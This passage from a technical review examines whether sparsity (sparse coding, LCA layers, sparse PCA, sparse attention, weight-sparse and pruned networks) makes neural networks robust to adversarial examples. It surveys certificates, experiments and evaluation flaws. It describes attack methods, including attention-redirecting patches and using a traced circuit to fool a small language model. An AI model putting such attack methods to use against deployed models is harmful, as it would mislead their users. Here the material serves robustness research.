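Suppose an attacker adds a change $v$ of Euclidean length at most $\nu$ to $x$. The change itself alters an inactive pattern's inner product with the residual by at most $\nu$, since the pattern has length 1. The reconstruction $D\varphi(x)$ also moves, by at most $\nu$ as Sulam and colleagues prove, which alters the inner product by at most another $\nu$. The total is at most $2\nu$, so if $\tau_s>2\nu$, those $p-s$ patterns stay inactive and only the other $s$ can switch on or off.

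The code could still change a lot if some patterns were nearly identical, because the layer could then exchange one for another. The constant $\eta_s$ limits this. It is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\eta_s)\|z\|_2^2\le\|Dz\|_2^2\le(1+\eta_s)\|z\|_2^2$$

holds for every code with at most $s$ nonzero entries, and the proof requires it to be below 1. Since the reconstruction moves by at most $\nu$, the code moves by at most $\nu/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$.

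The last step is the classifier, which gives class $j$ the score $W_j^\top\varphi(x)$. Let $\rho$ be the lead of the correct class over the runner-up and $c_W$ the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The perturbation reduces the lead by at most $c_W\nu/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$, so the answer stays the same for every change up to the certified radius

$$\nu(x)=\max_s\ \min\left\{\frac{\tau_s(x)}2,\ \frac{\rho\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c_W}\right\}.$$

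A larger $s$ widens the gap but also raises $\eta_s$, so the formula maximizes over $s$. If the two-pixel example has two classes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the lead is 0.70 and $c_W$ is 1.41. With $s=1$, the certified radius is 0.10, the smaller of 0.10 and 0.49. The certificate is very conservative here, because an attacker needs a change of length 0.64 to alter the answer.

### What the certificate covers

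A certificate, unlike accuracy under attack, gives a lower bound on robustness. It is computed from the weights and the image without running an attack, so a badly tuned attack or a masked gradient cannot inflate it.

The proof assumes that the optimisation problem is solved exactly, so it doesn't cover a layer that stops after a few rounds. Sulam and colleagues used 25 rounds of an approximate method during training. For certification, they used this method only to find the active patterns, then calculated the exact code. Since $\eta_s$ is generally intractable to compute, they replaced it with an upper bound based on the inner products between patterns, which makes the certified radius smaller.

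They first tested the certificate on artificial data with 120 nearly perpendicular patterns in 100 dimensions. As proved, PGD changed no labels within the certified radius. They then trained two models with 256 patterns on MNIST and certified 200 test digits. The gap cannot exceed $\lambda$, so no certified radius can exceed $\lambda/2$, which was 0.10 in one model and 0.15 in the other. The models correctly classified and certified a share of digits comparable to that of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the votes. Randomized smoothing needs far more computation, and its guarantee had a 0.01% chance of being wrong.

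A radius of 0.15 can be large or small, depending on the scale of the images. The theory assumes images of length at most 1, so 0.15 is at least 15% of an image's length. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 instead, 0.15 would be small, since changing all 784 pixels of a digit image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 0.88.

Sulam and colleagues also bounded how much the average loss under attack can differ between training images and new ones. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is $\sqrt{(d+1)p/m}$ times the largest possible loss, where $d$ is the number of pixels, $p$ the number of patterns and $m$ the number of training images. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, 256 patterns and 60,000 images, this is 1.8 times the largest possible loss, which is too large to be informative. The certificates for individual digits don't depend on this bound.

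### Units that inhibit one another

Neuroscientists proposed sparse coding as a model of the visual cortex, where active neurons suppress their neighbours. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) computes a sparse code in this way. Each unit $k$ has an internal state $u_k$ and an output $a_k$, which change over time according to

$$T\,\dot u_k=D_k^\top x-\sum_{n\ne k}(D_k^\top D_n)\,a_n-u_k,\qquad a_k=\max(u_k-\lambda,0).$$

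Here $T$ sets how fast the unit's state changes. The first term drives the unit according to how well its pattern matches the image. In the sum, each active unit inhibits it in proportion to the overlap between their patterns, and the last term makes the state decay. In the example with overlapping patterns, the first unit settles at a state of 1.0 and an output of 0.7. The second receives a drive of 0.8 and inhibition of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so its state settles at 0.24. Its output is zero because this is below the threshold of 0.3.

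In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) gave a geometric reason why such competition might help against attacks. A ReLU unit responds equally to all images that have the same inner product with its weights, so an attacker can activate it with an image that looks nothing like the pattern in those weights. In an LCA layer, a unit's response falls as the image departs from its pattern, because other units take over. Following the gradient therefore leads an attacker towards the pattern itself, which should make the change larger and easier for people to recognise. In one example, a handwritten 1 resembled a 3 by the time the network classified it as a 3.

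They trained networks with and without an LCA first layer on MNIST and on grey CIFAR-10 images, then ran a gradient attack until the network was 90% confident in a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack needed larger changes against the LCA network in all but one of their main comparisons. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and when more layers followed the LCA layer. But the distance at which an attack succeeds is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The attack would also need larger changes if the LCA network's gradients led it along an indirect path, even if the nearest adversarial example were no farther away.

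### Attacks through the sparse layer

An attacker can, in principle, differentiate through a sparse coding layer. If the layer runs a fixed number of iterations, ordinary software can compute the gradient through all of them. If it finds the exact code, the derivative of the active patterns' outputs with respect to the image is $(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}D_S^\top$, where $S$ is the set of active patterns, as long as small changes to the image leave $S$ the same. Inactive units have zero gradient, but so do inactive ReLU units.

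Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) tested such a layer in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*. They replaced the first layer of ResNet-18 with convolutional sparse coding, in which the patterns are small and can appear anywhere in the image, and ran two rounds of the solver. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 95.2%, compared with 95.5% for the ordinary network. Accuracy averaged over five levels of Gaussian noise was 50.6%, compared with 44.4%. Theory suggests raising $\lambda$ as noise increases, and doing this at test time increased the average to 64.9%. However, their method for choosing $\lambda$ requires knowing the type of noise.

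The same adjustment seemed to work against PGD:

| Network | Limit of 8/255 per pixel value | $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.01% | 29.5% |
| Sparse layer, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.11% | 30.0% |
| Sparse layer, $\lambda$ changed after the attack | 35.2% | 62.8% |

The middle row is the white-box result, where the sparse layer contributes almost nothing. In the last row, Dai and colleagues created the adversarial examples at $\lambda=0.1$ and classified them with a different $\lambda$, so the attacker had optimised against a different version of the network. An attacker who knew the new value could repeat the attack, so 35.2% measures how well adversarial examples transfer between two settings.

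*LCANets* (2022), a study of networks with an LCA first layer, drew attention to this problem in earlier work. Teti wrote in the slides for *LCANets* that attackers in previous tests knew little or nothing about the sparse layer. Teti included the work of Paiton and colleagues in this criticism, although their attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The LCA networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on unaltered images and videos, and considerably more accurate on corrupted images. They also held up fairly well against a black-box attack on UCF-101, a collection of videos of human actions, but they were not robust to PGD with full knowledge of the layer. The study concluded that this contradicted earlier hypotheses about sparse coding.

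It also reports that an LCA layer made adversarially trained networks considerably more robust. k-WTA appeared to have the same benefit, but the benefit disappeared under a better attack, so the LCA result needs to be tested with an attack designed for the combination of an LCA layer and adversarial training.

Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *LCANets++*, used LCA in several layers to classify speech. Their main test distinguished recordings of "yes", "no" and "stop" with a small network of two convolutional layers. The attacks changed the numbers that summarise each recording's frequencies, not the sound itself. At a limit of 0.03, accuracy was:

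| Network | Unaltered | Random noise | Black-box attack | Single gradient step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 86.3% | 86.4% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| LCA in first layer | 93.9% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| LCA in both layers | 95.0% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 41.4% | 56.7% |

The black-box attack did slightly less damage than random noise to all three networks, so it does not show how well they would resist a competent attacker. Dibbo and colleagues generated the adversarial examples using an imitation of the target network, and the examples evidently did not transfer to the target itself.

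With LCA in both layers, PGD was less effective than a single gradient step, even though PGD can take many steps within the same limit. Tripling the limit from 0.01 to 0.03 lowered accuracy under PGD by only 2.1 percentage points, from 58.8% to 56.7%. Both results suggest that the attack was stuck. Dibbo and colleagues do not state how they computed gradients through the two rounds of competition, and they report no adaptive attack. The 41.4% accuracy under the single step is therefore a better upper bound on accuracy under attack than 56.7%, and the true figure may be much lower.

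There is clearer evidence that adding one LCA layer made the network less robust to attack in this experiment. At a limit of 0.01, PGD cut its accuracy to 2.8%, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary network, and these successful attacks show a real weakness. The layer did improve accuracy on noisy recordings. For example, with real background noise 15 decibels below the speech, accuracy was 76.0% with the layer and 69.2% without it. Sparsity may not be the only cause of these differences, because the LCA layer also learned its patterns without labels, unlike the first layer of the ordinary network.

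### Sparse principal components

A simpler front end, based on principal component analysis (PCA), avoids the iterative computation. PCA compresses an image into a few numbers, each a weighted sum of pixels, with weights that preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. Sparse PCA also forces most of the weights to zero, so a person can see which few pixels each number depends on. The numbers themselves need not be sparse.

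Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compared the two in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. If $W$ is the matrix of component weights and a linear classifier with weights $u$ and bias $b$ follows it, then the margin for an image with label $y=\pm1$ is $m=y(u^\top Wx+b)$. The certified radii are

$$\varepsilon_\infty=\frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_1},\qquad \varepsilon_2=\frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_2},$$

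for a limit on each pixel and for a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. The list $W^\top u$ contains the overall weight of each pixel. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction reduces the margin by exactly $\varepsilon\|W^\top u\|_1$. These certificates are therefore exact, apart from the fact that real pixels cannot go below black or above white. For several classes, the same calculation applies to each pair.

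Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity shrinks both denominators. This is convincing only for the per-pixel limit, because they define every component, sparse or not, to have a Euclidean length of 1. Suppose two components, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0, 0), each have a margin of 0.2. The absolute weights add up to 2 in the first and 1 in the second, so the per-pixel radius doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The Euclidean radius is 0.2 for both, because their lengths are equal. With real data, the margin may also change, and Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity increases the radius only if the margin is preserved.

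The experiments used 100 to 200 components and added a small nonlinear network, which the exact certificates don't cover. On MNIST, each sparse component used about 5% of the pixels, or 39 out of 784. If all the weights in a component were equal in size, this would reduce their absolute sum by a factor of 4.5. The second task was to distinguish aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

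On MNIST, when a single gradient step could change each pixel by 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The difference was even larger under 40 steps of PGD. When the limit was on the Euclidean length of the change, the two methods performed similarly on MNIST for small changes, as the two-component example suggests. Sparse PCA did better for larger changes and on the aeroplane and frog images.

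Gradient masking is unlikely to explain sparse PCA's advantage under gradient attacks, since the front end is a fixed linear map and passes the gradient on exactly. Sparse PCA also kept a slight, though smaller, advantage under Square Attack with 5,000 queries. These results are the best evidence so far that a form of sparsity can support robustness, but the experiments used small networks and two easy tasks, and compared sparse PCA only with ordinary PCA.

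### From one layer to a deep network

The certificate of Sulam and colleagues applies to one sparse layer, solved exactly and followed by a linear classifier. A deep network could replace the linear classifier, but the guarantee would then depend on how much that network can magnify a change in the code. The usual bound on this magnification is the product of the layers' operator norms. A layer's operator norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change. If each of ten layers can double a change, the bound is 1,024, and the certified radius shrinks accordingly. Steunou and colleagues use the same kind of bound for nonlinear classifiers and note that it is more conservative.

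Convolutional patterns also make the certificate harder to apply, because it needs patterns that overlap little, and a small pattern usually overlaps strongly with a copy of itself moved by one pixel. Sulam and colleagues warn that the certificate's conditions may become prohibitive for this reason. The ResNet-18 of Dai and colleagues has convolutional patterns, many later layers and only two rounds of the solver, so its near-zero accuracy under PGD doesn't contradict the theorem.

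Stacking sparse layers doesn't automatically extend the guarantee, because each layer passes its errors to the next. Cazenavette and colleagues tried to avoid this by solving for the codes of all layers together, so that later layers could correct earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy on unaltered images was around 90%, networks with skip connections, which let information bypass some layers, were more robust when solved this way than when solved one layer at a time. The attack used gradients computed through every round of the iterative computation, but it took only a single step. They did not certify a radius for any image.

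## Sparse attention

When a transformer updates a token, sparse attention gives most tokens a weight of exactly zero, so they contribute nothing to the update. This could protect a model from an altered token that gets no weight, but it could also help an attacker whose token gets all the weight. Few experiments have tested sparse attention against altered inputs. The most relevant ones show no gain in robustness, though none seems to compare sparse and ordinary attention in otherwise identical models.

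### From scores to weights

In an attention step, a transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. To update a token, it takes the inner product of that token's query with every token's key, which gives each token a score. A normalising function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

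Suppose three tokens have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. Softmax makes each weight proportional to $e^{z}$, where $z$ is the score, which gives about (0.45, 0.37, 0.18). Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from all scores and sets negative results to zero:

$$p_i=\max(z_i-\tau,\,0).$$

It chooses $\tau$ so that the weights add up to 1. Here $\tau=0.4$, and the weights are (0.6, 0.4, 0).

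Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, used a family of functions that runs from softmax to sparsemax:

$$p_i=\max\big((\alpha-1)z_i-\tau,\,0\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

At $\alpha=2$ this is sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes softmax. With $\alpha=1.5$, the example gives (0.53, 0.39, 0.08). Each head learns its own $\alpha$ during training. On four translation datasets, these models translated about as well as softmax models or slightly better. Some heads became very sparse and others stayed dense, so Correia and colleagues suspected that making every head sparse would be a mistake.

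Top-k attention keeps the $k$ largest scores and applies softmax only to those. With $k=2$, the weights are (0.55, 0.45, 0). If the third score rises from 0.79 to 0.81 and overtakes the second, its weight jumps from 0 to 0.45, while under sparsemax it grows only from 0.26 to 0.27. Unlike sparsemax, top-k attention can therefore jump in the same way that made k-WTA's gradients misleading.

Draye and colleagues wanted an interpretable model, and they rejected top-k because it forces every token to attend to the same number of others. They instead gave each link between tokens a random gate that is open with probability $\sigma(q\cdot k)$, where $q$ is the query, $k$ is the key and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the expected number of open gates as long as the model still predicts text about as well as before. In their sparsest model, most tokens attend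 to nothing in a given head. Barez and colleagues trace the method to SPARTAN, a 2025 model that represents a scene as a set of objects.

### Do sparse weights explain the answer?

Sparse attention makes circuits smaller. Draye and colleagues tested the language model GPT-2 on copying a letter from earlier in a sequence. They needed 61 attention heads to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter, but only 9 after sparse training. They warn against treating such circuits as complete explanations.

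It is less clear that the weights reveal which words mattered. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers on two sentiment datasets, IMDb and SST, and a topic dataset, 20News. Attention in these classifiers assigns weights to the outputs of an encoder, and each output mixes information from many words. The researchers measured this mixing on a scale from 0, where a single word determines an output, to 1, where all words influence it equally. The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. A weight of zero on an output therefore doesn't mean the word at that position had no influence.

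Meister and colleagues also estimated each word's influence on the answer in two ways, from gradients and by deleting the word. On IMDb, the correlation between these estimates and the attention weights fell as attention became sparser. Neither estimate is a ground truth. They also cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions.

Another of their results is hard to interpret. They conclude that sparser attention spreads influence more evenly over the words, based on correlations of −0.41 to −0.94 between a sparsity setting and how evenly influence is spread. But they define a higher setting as sparser attention, so negative correlations should mean that sparser attention spreads influence less evenly.

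The study's "adversarial" experiments look for attention patterns that differ as much as possible from a model's own, without altering any text. Using a different pattern sharply reduced accuracy when the rest of the model stayed fixed, but not when the whole model was retrained to use it. These results bear on whether attention explains a decision, not on resistance to attack.

### Near-zero parameters are not sparse attention

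Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, credit attention with making transformers more robust through sparsity. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training at 8/255 per pixel value. They then attacked each network under this limit and under two limits absent from training, on the Euclidean length of the change and on the sum of its absolute values. Five of the networks were:

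| Network | Type | AutoAttack, 8/255 | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet | Convolution and attention | 39.9% | 32.2% |
| ViT | Transformer | 38.0% | 29.2% |
| ResNet | Convolutional | 45.4% | 14.3% |
| CvT | Transformer | 33.7% | 8.8% |

ResNet was the most robust of the five models to the kind of attack used in training, but many transformers were more robust to unfamiliar kinds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the share of learned parameters smaller than 1% of the largest. That share was high in PVTv2 and CoAtNet, especially among the parameters that produce queries, keys and values.

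This is approximate weight sparsity, since the parameters are small but mostly not zero. The analysis uses softmax attention, so every token still gets a positive weight. The theorem also treats the attention module as a fixed matrix, but an attacker who changes the image also changes the attention weights.

The evidence for this explanation is modest. CvT came last of the 20 networks, although it is a transformer. A penalty that pushed ResNet's parameters towards zero added only about two percentage points. Replacing convolution with attention in one, two and three stages of CoAtNet changed its accuracy under all attacks from 27.6% to 26.7%, 30.0% and 30.3% respectively. Attention may well help here, but the experiments don't isolate sparsity as the reason.

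### Cutting off a token or redirecting attention to it

Sparse attention leaves an attacker fewer useful tokens to target, but changes to those tokens affect the result more. With weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0), an attacker can change the third token's value by any amount without affecting the result, as long as the token's score stays below the threshold of 0.4. Softmax would pass on 18% of the change. But the first token now has a weight of 0.6 instead of the 0.45 it would have under softmax, so changes to its value do more damage.

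The attacker can also change the scores. If the third score rises to 2.0, sparsemax gives the third token all the weight and the other two none. Softmax gives it 60%, and would give it 99% only if its score rose to about 6.2. With the same starting scores, an attacker therefore needs a much smaller change to move all the weight to one token under sparsemax than to move nearly all of it under softmax. Training may offset this difference, because a network that uses sparsemax can learn a different range of scores.

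Attackers can redirect attention in practice, at least with softmax. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, replaced one square of 16 × 16 pixels in each photograph with an adversarial patch. The patch may look like anything, but the rest of the image stays unaltered. It covered 0.5% of the image and exactly one token of the vision transformer. Their attack adds a term to the loss that rewards a high average score for the patch's token,

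$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} B_{j,i^*},$$

where $B_{j,i^*}$ is the score that token $j$ gives to the patch's token $i^*$. The accuracy of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fell from 85.0% to 0.1%.

The extra term matters because ordinary PGD makes little use of the gradient through the attention weights. In the vision transformers that Lovisotto and colleagues examined, this gradient was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. PGD on the ordinary loss reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 13.5%, or to 3.1% with momentum. A gradient-free random search reduced it only to 49.8%, so comparing black-box and white-box attacks would not have exposed the problem.

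Sparse attention could make this route even harder for gradient-based attacks to find. Under sparsemax, a token below the threshold has a gradient of exactly zero through both its score and its value, so PGD can't detect that raising the score further would help. An attack on the raw scores would avoid this problem because the model computes them before it sets any weights to zero. A robustness test of sparsemax or top-k attention should therefore include such an attack.

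### What the stability analysis proves

Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, analysed how much the attention weights can change when the scores change. They prove bounds of the form

$$\|p-p'\|_1\le\xi\,\|z-z'\|_1,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are two lists of scores and $p$ and $p'$ the resulting weights. For softmax over $L$ tokens and for top-k attention, the constants are

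$$\xi_{\text{full}}=\frac{e^{\delta}}{L},\qquad \xi_{\text{top-}k}=\frac{e^{\delta_k}}{k}\Big(1+\frac1\Delta\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the range of all the scores, $\delta_k$ is the range of the scores that top-k attention keeps, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the lowest score it keeps and the highest score it drops.

Top-k attention can have a better bound than softmax when scores vary widely. For 1,000 tokens whose scores span a range of 10, the constant is 22 for softmax and 4.4 for top-5 attention, if the scores that top-5 keeps span a range of 2 and the gap is 0.5. But in the three-token example, top-2 attention has a worse constant than softmax, 1.48 compared with 0.82, and its constant would rise to about 62 if the gap shrank to 0.01.

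The theorem assumes a minimum gap for every input it covers, but an attacker can choose an input where a dropped token scores almost as high as a kept one. The gap then approaches zero, and the bound becomes useless. The constants are also only upper limits, so a smaller one doesn't prove that a model is less sensitive.

Ram and colleagues wanted to explain learning speed rather than robustness, and they report no adversarial attacks. On most of their eight artificial tasks, such as evaluating nested lists of operations, top-5 attention reached 95% training accuracy 1.4 to 8.8 times faster than full attention. Fixed patterns, such as attending only to neighbouring tokens, did not consistently help.

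### The few direct tests

The clearest attack results come from hard attention, in which an image classifier looks at a few regions and ignores the rest. *Saccader* (2019) describes such a model, which uses glimpses of 77 × 77 pixels from photographs of 224 × 224, and compares it with DRAM, an older design. The attacks could change each pixel value by only 2/255. One was PGD, and the other, SPSA, estimates the gradient from differences in the loss:

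| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 70.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| DRAM | 66.6% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet | 76.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Ignoring most of an image gave practically no protection. The attacker could alter every pixel, including those in the regions the model attended to, so it did not need to redirect the model's attention. A patch attack would be a fairer test of whether ignoring regions helps. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the results do not show whether hard attention would improve on adversarial training.

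Attacks that redirect attention can succeed even against an adversarially trained model. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski et al., 2019) presents a classifier that attends to an image in several steps. It was more robust on ImageNet than earlier models, but some successful attacks drew its attention away from the main object with recognisable structures from the wrong class.

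In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) measured the robustness of a small sparsemax transformer without using attacks. Because sparsemax is piecewise linear, they could write the transformer as a system of equations and inequalities and search for the smallest input change that alters its prediction. Masked gradients cannot distort the result. The transformer used ten moments of driving data to predict whether a car was about to leave its lane, and only the data for the last moment could change.

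Liao and colleagues compared the sparse-attention transformer with a network of similar size that had ordinary layers in place of attention. In a first test on 60 inputs, the transformer withstood larger changes than the ordinary network on 26, smaller changes on 32 and equal changes on two. They then trained five networks of each kind and checked 20 inputs per network, limiting the sum of the absolute changes to 0.01. The ordinary networks were robust on all 100 inputs and the transformers on 69. The 31 failures are real vulnerabilities, but it is unclear whether sparsity caused them because the researchers did not verify a softmax transformer. The networks were tiny, with about 1,600 units.

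Changing the attention formula can affect robustness even without sparsity. *QUEST* (2026) reports that a small vision transformer with "spherical" attention, which is not designed to produce zeros, outperformed one with standard attention under PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack. A fair test of sparsity would therefore change only the function that turns scores into weights.

Direct tests on text are even harder to find, although cutting off tokens might help most there, since an attacker often adds or changes only a few words. Draye and colleagues report no attacks on their sparse language models. In their design, a higher score both opens a token's gate and increases its softmax weight, so an attacker can do both by raising one number. If the gates remain random at test time, a tester would also have to average over them, as with the LWTA networks. Training removes links that the model doesn't need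 for ordinary text, but it doesn't directly limit how many links open when someone writes a text to fool the model.

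## Networks with few weights: pruning and weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can produce a network with few weights by pruning a trained dense network, which sets its least useful weights to zero, or by keeping most weights at zero during training. Language models trained with few weights contain unusually small and readable circuits, but their developers report only a few handmade attacks on them. Most of the evidence on robustness comes from pruned image classifiers. Removing scattered weights from these classifiers sometimes improves robustness, while concentrating the weights in a few units makes them easier to fool.

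### Training with most weights at zero

After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They still compute gradients for all weights, so a zeroed weight can grow back and displace another. The network starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. They try to leave every unit at least four nonzero weights so that fewer units stop responding.

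To find circuits, they wrote 20 small tasks in Python code, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the two need different code to add an item. For each task, a search learns an on/off switch for every unit and channel in the model. A switched-off part outputs its average activation over the training texts, so it carries no information about the current input. The search minimises the error on the task plus a penalty for every part left on. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth substitute in the backward pass, as an attacker does with BPDA.

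The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights between the parts that remain. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in sparse models are roughly 16 times smaller than those in equally predictive dense models. When Gao and colleagues did the reverse and switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

Some circuits are easy to trace even for someone who doesn't know the task. In the circuit that closes quotation marks, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A circuit that counts nested brackets is harder to isolate, because its six main channels have 283 connections.

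Sparser weights made a model of fixed size less capable, but widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both capability and interpretability. The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar capability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the strongest dense ones, and they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

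They therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel that encodes the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

### Can people interpret single weights?

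A small circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other texts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for one short description of when a weight matters that would hold across all of the model's training text. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule covering those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

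A rule's score depends on how much of a weight's effect occurs where the rule applies and how much occurs elsewhere. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.009, those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so this rule scores 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.75. Rules that apply to more than half of all tokens don't count, since a rule that applied to every token would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

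Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested samples of nonzero weights from the wide layers that follow attention. These are the shares that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Strict test on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

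A weight passes the strict test only if its average score is reliably high, not just raised by chance on one text. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models but does not specify which criterion was used.

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse one has only about 2% of its weights left, so the dense one may well contain more interpretable weights in total. But those weights are scattered among far more that nobody can explain. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the strict test, and knowing when a weight matters does not fully explain what it does.

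### Sparse weights without a simpler computation

A network with few weights can still perform a complex computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular but didn't make its computation more modular. Weights are modular if they divide the units into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. A network could have such groups and still need most of them for every image.

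This result may not apply to the models of Gao and colleagues. A pruned network first learns its computation while it is dense, whereas their models spend at least part of training with very few connections. *Sparse but Not Simpler* cites a critique of their circuits, titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. A circuit is unfaithful if it solves the task differently from the full model.

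Gao and colleagues concede part of this point. Replacing the rest of the model with average activations is a fairly lenient test. Their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with ones from other texts and exchanges activations that supposedly mean the same thing. Some units also still represent several concepts, especially in the more complex tasks.

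### Using a circuit to fool the model

Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit to find a way to attack their own model. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages its output over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it falls as more tokens follow them. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Ten tokens into the text, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list has 0.1. After twenty tokens, the nested list's average has dropped to 0.1, the same as the flat list's at ten. As this predicts, the full model closed long nested lists with only one bracket. Unmatched opening brackets in a code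 comment before a flat list made the model close the list with two.

The long lists also fooled dense models of similar capability, so sparsity didn't cause this weakness. But sparsity made the weakness easier to find, which helps attackers as well as developers.

Gao and colleagues report no automated search for adversarial text and no attack success rates for sparse and dense models, so their experiments don't show whether weight sparsity changes how easily an attacker can fool a language model. There is more evidence from pruned image classifiers, but it is less direct.

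### Moderate and extreme pruning

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave an early argument for pruning in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. It uses the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which a change in the input can change the difference between two class scores. If the correct class leads class $k$ by $g_y(x)-g_k(x)$, no change smaller than

$$\frac{g_y(x)-g_k(x)}{L}$$

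can put class $k$ ahead. (The formula applies within a neighbourhood of $x$ where $L$ is valid.) They proved that removing weights at random lowers an upper bound on the expected value of $L$, and concluded that moderate sparsity should make a network more robust.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because removing weights can also reduce the lead. For example, halving all the weights in the last layer halves both $L$ and the lead, so the network is exactly as robust as before. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two shrinks by a larger factor.

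Guo and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, retraining each time. Robustness rose at first, then fell sharply once too few weights were left. The fall sometimes began while accuracy on unaltered images was still normal, so a developer who checks only that accuracy could miss it.

They also tested two extremely sparse MNIST networks from an earlier study of pruning:

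| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy after a single gradient step | Average change needed to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The last column gives the Euclidean length of the changes found by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the network's answer. The dense network does better in three of the four comparisons, all but the single gradient step against LeNet-300-100.

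A penalty on activations produced a similar pattern. In LeNet-300-100, accuracy after a single gradient step rose from 28.6% to 39.9% as the share of inactive units rose from 45% to 76%, then fell to 21.0% when 95% were inactive.

The evidence that extreme pruning does harm is fairly strong, since the attacks found real adversarial examples. The benefit of moderate pruning is less certain. Guo and colleagues used four attacks, but those that limited the change to each pixel took only a single gradient step, with and without a random start. They did not use PGD or any attack that works without gradients. Pruning doesn't add discontinuities or randomness, so there is less reason to suspect masked gradients than with k-WTA, but a stronger attack might still have shown no benefit.

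### The condition number

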